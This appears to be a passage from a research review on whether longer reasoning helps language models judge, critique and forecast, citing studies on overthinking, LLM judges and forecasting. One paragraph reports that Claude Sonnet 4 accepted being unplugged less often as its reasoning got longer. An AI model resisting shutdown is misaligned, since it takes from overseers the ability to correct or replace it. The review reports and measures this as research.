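The other three tasks gave mixed results. Asking people to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true makes them worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of such problems, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53% to 94%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without reasoning, dropped from 73% to 68%. The people in the original experiment had no training in logic, whereas models' training data includes a great deal of it. People solve a puzzle about tilting glasses of water better by imagining the movement than by talking about it, but reasoning made no clear difference to the models' performance on it.

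The last task was Dijksterhuis's choice of apartments, with 80 features for each apartment. Reasoning usually helped the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was far ahead, and from 50% to 62% when it was only slightly ahead. Liu, Geng and colleagues attribute the contrast with people to the models' better memory, since every statement stays available while a model reasons. A simpler explanation, given the failed replications, is that deliberating probably never made people worse at this task.

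The apartment task closely resembles a choice between research proposals, but its answer key makes it much easier. GPT-4o rated each feature's effect on an average tenant from −5 to 5, and the best apartment was the one with the highest average. A model can do well by estimating similar ratings and adding them up. The foundation has no such ratings, and people disagree about what they should be.

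Psychology was a good guide to tasks on which reasoning fails. Liu, Geng and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from a survey by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 results from the survey had as large an average drop in accuracy as theirs. The comparison doesn't show how often reasoning lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. Almost all the models reasoned only because they were prompted to.

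### Distracting details

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether nine reasoning models performed worse as they reasoned for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the forced condition, the prompt combined a token budget with a phrase such as "don't think", "think harder" or "ultrathink". OpenAI's models, which had no such budget, ran at low, medium and high effort instead. In the natural condition, the prompt set no budget, and the researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank.

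In the simplest questions, the model has to count two objects. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask for the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, and 85–90% of the time with the longest reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy in the forced condition fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 stayed about as accurate with the probability statements, and improved with longer reasoning when the irrelevant material was code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural condition with five probability statements.

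In the failed attempts, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, trying to use everything in the prompt. Using everything would usually be sensible with a research proposal, where most details are there for a reason.

A variant worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. One prompt gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and began to solve it. Adding irrelevant statements to these prompts tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. A model judging research could similarly recognise a familiar type of proposal and repeat the standard objection even when it doesn't apply.

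In the task closest to an open judgment, models predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. In the public dataset that supplied the real grades, study hours were by far the best predictor (a correlation of 0.73). Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it answered immediately. As its reasoning got longer, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Wilson and Schooler think something very similar happened to their students. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got steadily worse in the forced condition, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got better. For several other models, the changes were too small or too noisy to interpret.

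Adding examples to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the prompt described 8 or 16 other students and gave their real grades, every model made smaller errors, and Opus 4 relied on study hours at every length of reasoning. The models looked for the most similar students among the examples and used those students' grades as a starting point.

The last main task consists of 200 logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives where, who has which job, and so on. In the forced condition, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning got longer. In the natural condition, longer attempts were less accurate for all three models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail. The table gives the accuracy trends for these models.

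| Task | Length | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | forced | falls | stable | no fall like the natural one |
| | natural | falls | falls slightly | falls sharply |
| Counting, code distractors | forced | falls | rises | no clear change |
| | natural | falls, but less | rises with one distractor, noisy with more | stable |
| Grades, no examples | forced | falls | little change | falls |
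| | natural | slight fall, within noise | little change | slight rise, within noise |
| Logic puzzles | forced | rises, falls, recovers | mostly noise, rises on the largest puzzles | falls |
| | natural | falls | falls | falls sharply |

Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to produce failures. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. It fell little with longer reasoning even on a set of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning can hurt trained reasoning models, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The harm also depends on the model, since the distractors that misled Opus 4 barely affected o3.

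Gema and colleagues also ran tests that have no correct answer. One set included questions such as how the model would feel if developers unplugged it because they had built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4's forced reasoning got longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it barely changed. On most of the other safety questions, length made little difference for any model. Longer reasoning evidently can shift a model's answers steadily in one direction even on questions with no correct answer, and the direction can differ between models.

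### Why long answers are so often wrong

Comparisons between short and long answers are misleading if the model decides the length. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and a model answers them in 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. On the hard half, a quick answer would be right 30% of the time, but the model uses 5,000 tokens and is right 50% of the time. Comparing answers only by length would show 90% accuracy for the short ones and 50% for the long ones, even though the longer reasoning raised accuracy on the hard questions by 20 points.

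*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that the length of a chain of thought depends partly on how closely a problem resembles the training data. It also cites work that found that models reason more as problems get harder, but less on the hardest ones, even when they have tokens left. Length is therefore an unreliable measure of difficulty, and experimenters can't easily correct for difficulty afterwards.

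Even among answers to the same question, longer ones can be wrong more often without length being the cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that wrong answers on hard benchmarks, including the 2024 AIME, used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. Wang and colleagues call this "underthinking", because the models abandoned ideas too early. The extra length looks more like a result of not finding a good idea than the cause of the error, since a model that finds one can finish and stop.

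In the natural condition of Gema and colleagues' study, models choose how long to reason, and five answers to the same question are ranked by reasoning length. This removes differences between questions but not between attempts. In the logic puzzles, a false deduction early on leads to contradictions later. The model then tests one arrangement after another, and the attempt ends up long and wrong. Gema and colleagues saw much of this hypothesis testing in the longest attempts. They conclude that models make more mistakes when they choose the length of their reasoning than when an outside budget sets it, but the results fit equally well with early mistakes making attempts longer.

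DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting questions fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. This is the most dramatic result in the study, but R1 showed no such pattern in the forced condition. Most of the 40-point drop probably reflects which attempts became long, since only a forced comparison can show the effect of the additional reasoning. Opus 4's smaller decline is better evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because it appeared in both conditions.

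Forcing the length of reasoning also creates problems. In Gema and colleagues' experiments, models wrote more when prompted to, but the length requested only loosely matched the length produced. The word "ultrathink" in a prompt may also suggest that the question is difficult, which is misleading when the task is to count an apple and an orange. The effort settings of commercial models may give less of a hint about difficulty, but the developer decides what they do.

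### Telling a model to keep thinking

Early work on overthinking focused mostly on wasted tokens. In 2024 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models used far more tokens than ordinary language models on simple arithmetic, such as 2 + 3, with hardly any gain in accuracy. When Ghosal and colleagues kept inserting "Wait", the extra reasoning eventually lowered accuracy too. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 82.2% of grade-school mathematics problems when it could stop by itself, using 385 tokens on average. With the insertions, its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Dividing the same 16,000 tokens among separate reasoning chains and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by about 10 points over the model's normal answers.

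To support their explanation that the answers become more scattered, Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer. On a set of harder problems, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. It then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%. Those last two figures are hard to reconcile, because if Ghosal and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, an entropy of 3.0 is what 20 equally likely answers would produce. The measure may be counting differently worded versions of the same answer as different answers. If so, part of the increase reflects only differences in wording, and the explanation is less well supported than the accuracy figures.

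A simpler explanation is that the word "Wait" implies that something is wrong. A small model that has solved a problem correctly may start to change its answer after reading "Wait" in its own reasoning for the tenth time. This would be like making people deliberate for three minutes over a decision they had already made in 30 seconds. We could then infer little from it about a model that chooses to keep reasoning because it has noticed a problem.

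The same method, inserting "Wait" until the reasoning reaches a minimum length, can give a different result on harder questions. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) used it to test models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Qwen3-8B solved 23% with no thinking, 47% with 2,000 tokens, 73% with 20,000 and 67% with 24,000. The final drop is only two problems, so accuracy seems to level off. More thinking may still help with competition problems at 20,000 tokens, whereas a model has little left to discover on grade-school problems after the first thousand.

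Parallel sampling was also less clearly superior here. With a total of 24,000 tokens, a majority vote over three chains solved 63% of the problems, slightly fewer than a single long chain. When the model read three shorter attempts and wrote a combined answer, it solved 80%. This method also gave Qwen3-8B its highest score on the 2025 contest at the same budget, but it did not produce a similar gain for the weakest of the three models. These results come from small models and few problems, but they suggest that combining several attempts can solve problems that a majority vote misses.

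### Results from 2026

The models in these experiments are at least a year old, and those tested by Liu, Geng and colleagues are even older, but tests from early 2026 on related tasks found some of the same problems. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of commonsense questions that are easy to get wrong. Extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means because it let the model reconsider an overly literal reading. It hurt accuracy on some questions about everyday physics and some that depend on a trick of wording, where the model's immediate answer was sometimes right but further reasoning led it to a wrong one.

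*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Longer reasoning was associated with failure, though this alone could be another case of hard questions producing long answers. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens also improved performance, which is much better evidence that some of the reasoning was harmful, because the experimenters imposed the limit. Performance was best with a moderate amount of reasoning.

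Models in that study also often looked at the multiple-choice options first and then built a justification for one of them. They were better at resisting wrong options when they had to work out an answer before matching it to the list. The foundation's question, which of two proposals is better, has the same form. A model may pick one at the start and spend several thousand words defending it. Asking the model to write down what a good project would need to achieve, before it sees either proposal, might help for the same reason.

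Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and the simplest failures will probably disappear first. A developer who learns that a model miscounts two pieces of fruit can generate thousands of similar questions and train the model on them. A habit of overrating tidy budgets could last much longer, because the developer has no answer key to train against and may never notice the habit.

### From known answers to open questions

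Accuracy can be measured only on questions with known answers, so every task in this section on which accuracy fell has one. These experiments provide several counterexamples to the claim that more reasoning is always at least as good as less, and one is enough to refute it. They can't show how often longer reasoning does harm on open questions, because nobody has a representative sample of such questions with answers, and most of these tasks were chosen or built to make reasoning fail.

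The causes of the failures are more useful than the rates, because a model can replace a good criterion with a plausible one whether or not an answer key exists. On the grades task, Opus 4 went from relying on hours of study to relying on sleep and stress, which are both reasonable things to mention about a student. A model comparing research proposals could similarly shift from the quality of the test data to the team's enthusiasm, and every sentence of its argument would sound sensible. The grades task also suggests a remedy. The foundation could show the model a dozen earlier proposals and their outcomes. That might improve predictions about whether a team will publish, but it would not settle how much a published result is worth.

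The counting tasks are less similar to open questions, because the experimenters knew which statements were irrelevant. Deciding what is relevant is a large part of judging a proposal. A model that thinks longer and considers more details may be getting distracted, or may have noticed that a detail matters.

An experimenter could separate these cases without knowing which proposal is better. They would add a paragraph that clearly should not affect the choice, such as a short history of the polygraph in the probe proposal, and measure how often the verdict changes at low and high effort. Some verdicts change anyway when a model answers twice, so they would also have to repeat the original question at each setting. If 10% of verdicts change on a simple repeat at high effort and 18% change with the added paragraph, the paragraph accounts for 8 points. If the same difference is only 2 points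 at low effort, longer reasoning has made the judge easier to distract.

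## Experiments on grading and critique

Judging answers with an LLM is much closer to the foundation's task than most of the puzzles above are. To test an LLM judge, researchers show it a request with one or two answers, ask it to give a mark or pick the better answer, and compare its verdict with a label fixed in advance. With two answers, random guessing is right half the time.

What a test of an AI judge measures depends on where the label comes from. If one answer contains a wrong calculation, the judge can find the label by redoing the calculation, so the test measures mathematics as much as judgment. The judge can't do this when the label records which of two poems most readers preferred. Many benchmarks mix both kinds of question and report a single average.

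The model should also stay the same, so the best experiments use hybrid models, such as the Qwen 3 family, whose thinking mode the experimenter can turn on or off.

### The same judge with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in four categories. Each model judged every pair in both orders. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes. For the largest model, it took only 1.8 times as much computation.

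The table gives the largest model's results. Consistency is the share of verdicts, on a sample of pairs, that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

| Category | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Consistency, off | Consistency, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
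| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Almost all of the gain comes from two categories, Reasoning and Chat Hard. Reasoning covers mathematics and programming, where one answer is right and the other wrong. Many Chat Hard pairs contain one answer that follows the instructions and another that looks better but doesn't follow them. A judge can settle those pairs by checking the instructions, although the category sounds closer to open judgment. On ordinary chat, the judge was already right 95% of the time and had little room to improve.

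Other uses of extra computation helped less. A majority vote over three quick verdicts added less than a point. Seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points but took eight times the computation. A reference answer written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added about 6 points with little extra computation. On the safety questions, a written list of criteria was better than thinking, at 95.3%. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out that policy without being given it.

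Jayarao and colleagues also ran a test similar to the distraction test suggested for the foundation. They added an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that one of the two assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. Verdicts stayed the same 89% of the time with thinking off and 94% with it on. When they instead added a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, the figures were 87% and 92%. Some verdicts would have changed even if the judges had been asked again with nothing added. Still, reasoning made these judges harder to distract, whereas it made Claude Opus 4 easier to distract on a fruit-counting task.

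### When checking helps and when it doesn't

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison on three benchmarks, with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. The judges generated 6 to 19 times as many tokens when reasoning. Jayarao's factor of 1.8 is much lower, but it also includes the computation needed to read the answers, which is the same in both modes.

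The "non-reasoning" judges in this study still wrote a short explanation before their verdict. The results therefore show how much long reasoning improves on a few sentences of comparison, which may differ from how much it improves on an immediate verdict.

Accuracy rose most in mathematics and coding. It rose little on safety and knowledge questions, and in some cases it fell. Zhang and colleagues looked at individual verdicts to find out why.

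In one pair, the answers had to count the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The quick judge preferred the answer with the fuller explanation, even though that answer miscounted the factors in 49. The reasoning judge calculated the total itself, 7 + 1 = 8, and picked the other answer. In another pair, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges immediately identified the correct answer, so the extra reasoning didn't help.

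The third case was a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The quick judge was right. The reasoning judge considered whether the test should focus on the dominant arm and whether one answer had properly explained the choice of frequency, then preferred the wrong answer. Opus 4 made a similar mistake when it predicted students' grades from sleep and stress. These three cases were selected, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

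Reasoning corrects some verdicts but also makes others wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, to decide for each pair whether to use a quick judge or a reasoning one. With two models based on Llama 3.1, the quick judge was right 67.3% of the time and the reasoning judge 79.9%. The router was right 80.9% of the time, at 2.9 times the quick judge's cost, compared with 4.1 times for the reasoning judge. The router could only beat the reasoning judge because the quick judge was right on some pairs that the reasoning judge got wrong.

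The judges couldn't decide for themselves when to deliberate. When the researchers asked the quick Qwen judges whether a pair needed careful thought, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. A foundation that leaves this decision to the model may end up paying for deliberation on everything.

### Many opinions from one judge

Parallel sampling is the other way to use more computation on a verdict. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, for this purpose. Each time it reads a set of answers, the judge writes its own criteria, criticises the answers against them and scores each one from 1 to 10. The researchers add up each answer's scores from many separate readings. Different readings can apply different criteria, so the total might reflect more considerations than any single reading.

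Averaged over several benchmarks, one reading scored 67.9, eight readings combined by voting scored 70.6, and 32 scored 71.0. These figures overstate the benefit of voting, because the single reading included random variation in word choice. Without that variation, a single reading scored 69.9, only about one point below the score for 32. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from removing noise that the sampling had introduced.

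Filtering the readings helped more than voting. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to recognise bad readings and kept the better half of the 32, which raised the score to 72.8. A good filter can remove shared errors, which voting leaves in place. The filter needed an answer key during training because it learned from readings whose verdicts were known to be right or wrong.

The result was weaker on the benchmark of human preferences, where plain voting raised accuracy from 64.7% to 65.3% and the filter raised it to 67.2%. The researchers also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on 300 pairs from RewardBench, and it did worse than a smaller DeepSeek model that had received only the first stage of judge training. R1 had no such training, so this comparison is better evidence about the value of judge training than about the effect of longer reasoning.

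Having a model write down criteria before judging had mixed effects. On difficult chat pairs, it raised the accuracy of an untrained Gemma model from 59.1% to 64.0% but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged (76.1% without criteria and 75.9% with them). Good criteria evidently help, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify them. When they kept only criteria that had led to correct verdicts, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma 68.0%.

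### Reports, surveys and other long documents

Most benchmark answers are a few hundred words long, but a research proposal may run to dozens of pages. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert-labeled documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens for *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off.

Thinking lowered average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5% across the four kinds of prompt tested, though it raised accuracy from 38.0% to 46.4% on one set of research reports. The losses were largest on scientific surveys. With the plainest prompt, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 39.0% for ranking surveys by structure and from 61.8% to 45.5% for ranking them by content.

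Reasoning itself may not have made the judge so much worse. The surveys average nearly 29,000 tokens, and the judge has to rank four at a time. Chen and colleagues count a verdict as wrong if the text exceeds the model's limit, and a long chain of reasoning uses up part of that limit. With the surveys excluded, the average for the plainest prompt was almost the same in both modes (52.6% with thinking off and 52.8% with it on).

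Chen's judge also ran without random variation in its choice of words in both modes, whereas Jayarao and colleagues followed the recommended settings for Qwen's thinking mode, which include some variation. With thinking on, Chen's judge got worse at deciding whether the final answer to a problem was correct, falling from 49.7% to 45.9%. Other experiments found their biggest gains on this kind of task, so the settings may have handicapped the thinking mode. The safest reading is that the large benefit on short mathematical answers did not carry over to long documents in this test. The test doesn't establish that reasoning makes judges of long documents worse.

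### Questions of taste

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and tried to avoid large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality and style. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The remaining differences should therefore be fairly clear and a matter of taste.

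Fourteen general-purpose models averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Models described as reasoning models did no better than the others, with a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning and accuracy. OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 48.1% on the English pairs, and Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without a thinking mode, scored 68.7%.

This comparison is weak evidence about reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Ying and colleagues also list DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini among the standard models, although both reason at length before they answer. A correlation based on this grouping would probably be close to zero even if reasoning had an effect.

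The paper's abstract suggests the opposite, comparing 81.8% accuracy for judges trained to reason before scoring with 52.7% for judges trained to give a score directly. But 81.8% is the English score of the best of three reasoning judges, and the other two scored 62.5% and 56.8%. The 52.7% is an average over four direct judges, the best of which scored 62.6% in English. The two groups' scores overlap, and their training differed in other ways too. One reasoning judge learned these preferences very well, but the experiment can't show whether its reasoning was responsible.

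Chen and colleagues' test includes 263 of these pairs and compares one model's verdicts with thinking on and off. Each pair was judged in both orders, which gives 526 verdicts per setting. Thinking raised the number of correct verdicts from 324 to 336, a gain of about 2 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. The judge was also less consistent with thinking on. It gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders on 21% of the pairs, compared with 16% with thinking off. On 90 pairs of medical reviews, which it compared for insight, that rate rose from 21% to 38%.

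Jayarao's judges became more consistent when they reasoned, especially on mathematics and programming. A correct calculation gives the same result whichever answer comes first. There is no similar check on an argument about which story is more moving, so a judge that starts by praising the first story may reason its way to preferring it. The settings of Chen's experiment could also explain part of the difference.

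An LLM judge that agrees with people on one set of texts may not agree with them on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories that reasoning models and ordinary models wrote from the same prompts, pairing GPT-5 with GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose their LLM judge because its ratings of earlier stories had correlated fairly well with people's (0.65). Seven people also read all 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story.

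The human readers in the psychological-depth study preferred the reasoning model's story 55% of the time, with large differences between readers. The LLM judge preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs. The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which people cared about less. Because it favored the reasoning model's stories much more consistently than people did, a developer who trained a model on its verdicts would be rewarding a style that many readers don't prefer. The experiment varied how the stories were written, not how long the judge reasoned, so it doesn't show whether more deliberation would have helped.

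### Finding flaws

Critique is easier to check than taste but harder to check than mathematics, because a flaw such as the probe proposal's single list of sentences is hard to find but easy to confirm. A critic can therefore be useful even if its overall verdicts are unreliable, as long as it names specific flaws and enough of them are real.

The clearest evidence that extra reasoning helps models find more flaws comes from mathematics. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) uses ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. The solutions average between seven and eight steps. A model acting as critic must identify the first error or report that there is none. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, falls if it misses an error, points to the wrong step or objects to a correct solution.

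Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, scored 45.0. A version of the same size trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored 75.5. The researchers increased this critic's computation in two ways. A majority vote over eight complete readings alone raised the score to 77.8. Examining each step separately, with a similar amount of computation, raised it to 78.6. Combining the two methods raised it to 82.8.

The other three reasoning models in the comparison also did better with separate examination than with voting. Separate examination forces the critic to look at every step, whereas a critic that reads the whole thing eight times may skim the same step every time. This suggests that the foundation would do better to ask about the test data, the timetable and the budget one at a time than to ask ten times whether the proposal is sound.

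Checking each step separately also gives a critic more chances to raise false alarms. If it wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, it will object to about 15% of flawless eight-step solutions (1 − 0.98^8). On the easiest set of problems, separate checking lowered the DeepSeek-trained critic's F1 score from 83.9 to 80.3, although it helped on all three harder sets. False alarms could be the reason, but F1 combines them with missed errors, so we can't tell from the score alone.

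How much harm false alarms do depends on how the objections are used. Suppose longer reasoning lets a critic find eight of ten real flaws instead of five, but raises its false objections from three to twelve. If a person at the foundation checks every objection, finding three more real flaws may be well worth the extra time. If a model counts the objections to each proposal and rejects the one with more, the longer critique could easily make the decision worse. Researchers testing critique should therefore report found flaws and false alarms separately at each level of effort.

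A model can detect an error without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes an error in its reasoning, never comments on it, and still corrects it in the final answer. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity connected with this ability. Strengthening the pattern made models more accurate and better at recognising errors, and suppressing it made them worse. The ability is weak in the models studied, but it means some of the gain from better critique may not require more text.

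Omissions are harder to find than wrong steps, because there is no particular sentence to examine. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The answer runs to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general matters, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A research proposal can fail in the same way if it describes its methods at length but says almost nothing about its main difficulty. ProcessBench doesn't include omissions of this kind, so a model that does well on it may still miss them.

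### Judges persuaded by someone else's reasoning

Seeing the reasoning behind an answer could help a judge, since an error is often easier to spot in the argument than in the conclusion, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models answer factual and mathematical questions, then asked other models whether each answer was correct. The judges saw the answer either alone or with its chain of reasoning. They gave their verdicts immediately, so the experiment measures the effect of reading reasoning, not producing it.

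Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered only 23% of one set of factual questions correctly. A separate Qwen3-8B judge accepted half of the wrong answers when it saw the answers alone, and 86% of them when it also saw the reasoning. One wrong answer misidentified a woman in a music video. In its reasoning, the model invented a connection between the woman it named and the band, then repeated the claim as if checking it.

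Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84% because most of the answers were wrong. If half of them had been right and these error rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

The reverse happened on easy arithmetic problems, where 94% of the answers were right. Reading the reasoning raised the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy from 75% to 95%, but the judge was accepting 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have scored 94%. Accuracy alone can therefore make a judge look good even if it accepts too many answers on easy questions or rejects too many on hard ones.

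Reasoning also persuaded the stronger judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning, including wrong ones. Stronger models seem to write more convincing wrong answers. This matters for judging proposals because an able team can usually make a weak plan sound reasonable.

Tu and colleagues tested what persuaded the judges by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days, without changing the answers. GPT-4o accepted 49% of the answers without the statements, 39% with them at the end, and 18% with them at the beginning. Making the statements false as well as irrelevant had no consistent further effect on GPT-4o. Its verdict depended heavily on whether the argument read smoothly, especially at the start, although smoothness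 has little to do with whether an answer is true.

Models are no more sceptical of their own reasoning than a separate judge is. Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to judge its answers immediately after producing them. 37% of the answers were right, but it accepted 61%, almost the same share as a separate copy that read the same reasoning. A copy that saw only the answers accepted 54%. For a second opinion on an objection, the foundation may do better to give another judge the proposal and a one-sentence statement of the flaw, without the several thousand words of reasoning behind it.

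## Forecasting: experiments on reasoning effort and the record of deployed systems

Forecasts are scored against later outcomes that nobody knows when the model makes its prediction, whereas in the grading experiments someone had decided the right verdict before the judge gave its own. A model therefore can't forecast well by imitating anyone's taste. This makes forecasting the best available test of judgment on open questions, although it covers only questions that later events settle.

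The safest way to test forecasting is to ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes. The benchmark ForecastBench does this, and Epoch AI notes that the answers therefore cannot have been in a model's training data. But waiting takes months, and nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions. Many experimenters instead ask a model about past events that occurred after its training data ends, and let it read only the news available at the time.

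When a forecasting test replays past questions, the answers can leak to the AI. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated forecaster that asked a commercial search engine for pages dated no later than 30 January 2026. The search returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medallists of an Olympic ski race held in February, because someone had updated the page after the race. Errors like this are why *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims, based on replayed questions, that AI has matched the best human forecasters.

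### Five levels of effort on 330 questions

Goel and colleagues avoided the leak by storing 7.36 million news articles offline and showing each model only those published by the simulated date. The simulation runs one day at a time from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026. Its 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, come from Al Jazeera's reporting over that period. The model works as an agent that can search the articles, run programs and keep notes. It names up to five possible answers, gives each a probability, and can revise them until the question closes.

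The Brier skill score used here extends the Brier score to questions with several possible answers and reverses it so that higher is better. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores −1.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best of the models tested. At its highest effort, the answer it rated most likely was right 25% of the time. Goel and colleagues ran it at each of its five effort settings. Accuracy and skill score both improved with effort up to the second-highest setting, but the highest gave no further improvement. The largest gain in skill score came from turning reasoning on.

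With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a strongly negative skill score, far worse than declining to forecast, although its accuracy fell much less. The two measures can differ widely because the skill score also depends on the probabilities a forecaster assigns. Suppose a forecaster's favourite answer is right on 20% of the questions. If the forecaster gives that answer a probability of 0.9 every time, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.45. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.2 instead, the average is +0.04.

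Much of GPT-5.5's gain from its first bit of reasoning therefore probably came from more modest probabilities, and only some of it from better guesses. This fits Goel and colleagues' observation that models spent many reasoning tokens deciding which number to state. Better calibration is an improvement in judgment, but a developer might get part of it with much less computation by shrinking every quick probability according to a fixed rule. The experiment doesn't include that comparison. GPT-5.5 was also still overconfident at full effort, giving its favourite a probability of at least 0.5 in 27% of the cases where that favourite was wrong.

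### Thinking or searching?

GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls (actions such as searching or opening a file) at high effort than at the lower settings. The effort setting thus changed how much the model read as well as how long it thought, and the theory of thinking without new evidence suggests that the reading could easily matter more.

Goel and colleagues also measured how much reading improved accuracy, with all runs at the highest effort. GPT-5.5 finished with 24.8% accuracy when new articles arrived every day and 17.9% when they froze the collection on the first day. They also asked each question separately, one day before its answer became known. The model got 31.2% right when it could search freely, about twice as many as when it received only the results of a single search for the question's title.

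These runs vary the searching and hold the effort setting fixed. Nobody varied the effort while holding the articles fixed, which would show how much more reasoning helps when a model has nothing new to read. The frozen run gives a hint, because GPT-5.5 kept revising its forecasts for three months without new articles. Each revision tended to make it more confident, and its skill score eventually fell below zero. The set-up may have encouraged this by offering a chance to revise every day. Still, a model that spends longer and longer on the foundation's two proposals without learning anything new about either might also grow more confident and judge them worse.

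Models also had trouble recovering from a poor first answer. Goel and colleagues gave several models the opening forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus, and let them revise. None got back to a skill score of zero by the end, even though some had positive scores when they started from their own forecasts, and all received repeated feedback on how badly the inherited forecasts were doing. They may have left many of those forecasts unchanged. On the 46 questions that every model revised, scores rose quickly, but these were probably the questions with the clearest news. In the ordinary runs too, models sometimes treated their own earlier notes as established fact. If the foundation wants a considered verdict, it should probably ask for one from scratch instead of asking the model to reconsider its quick verdict.

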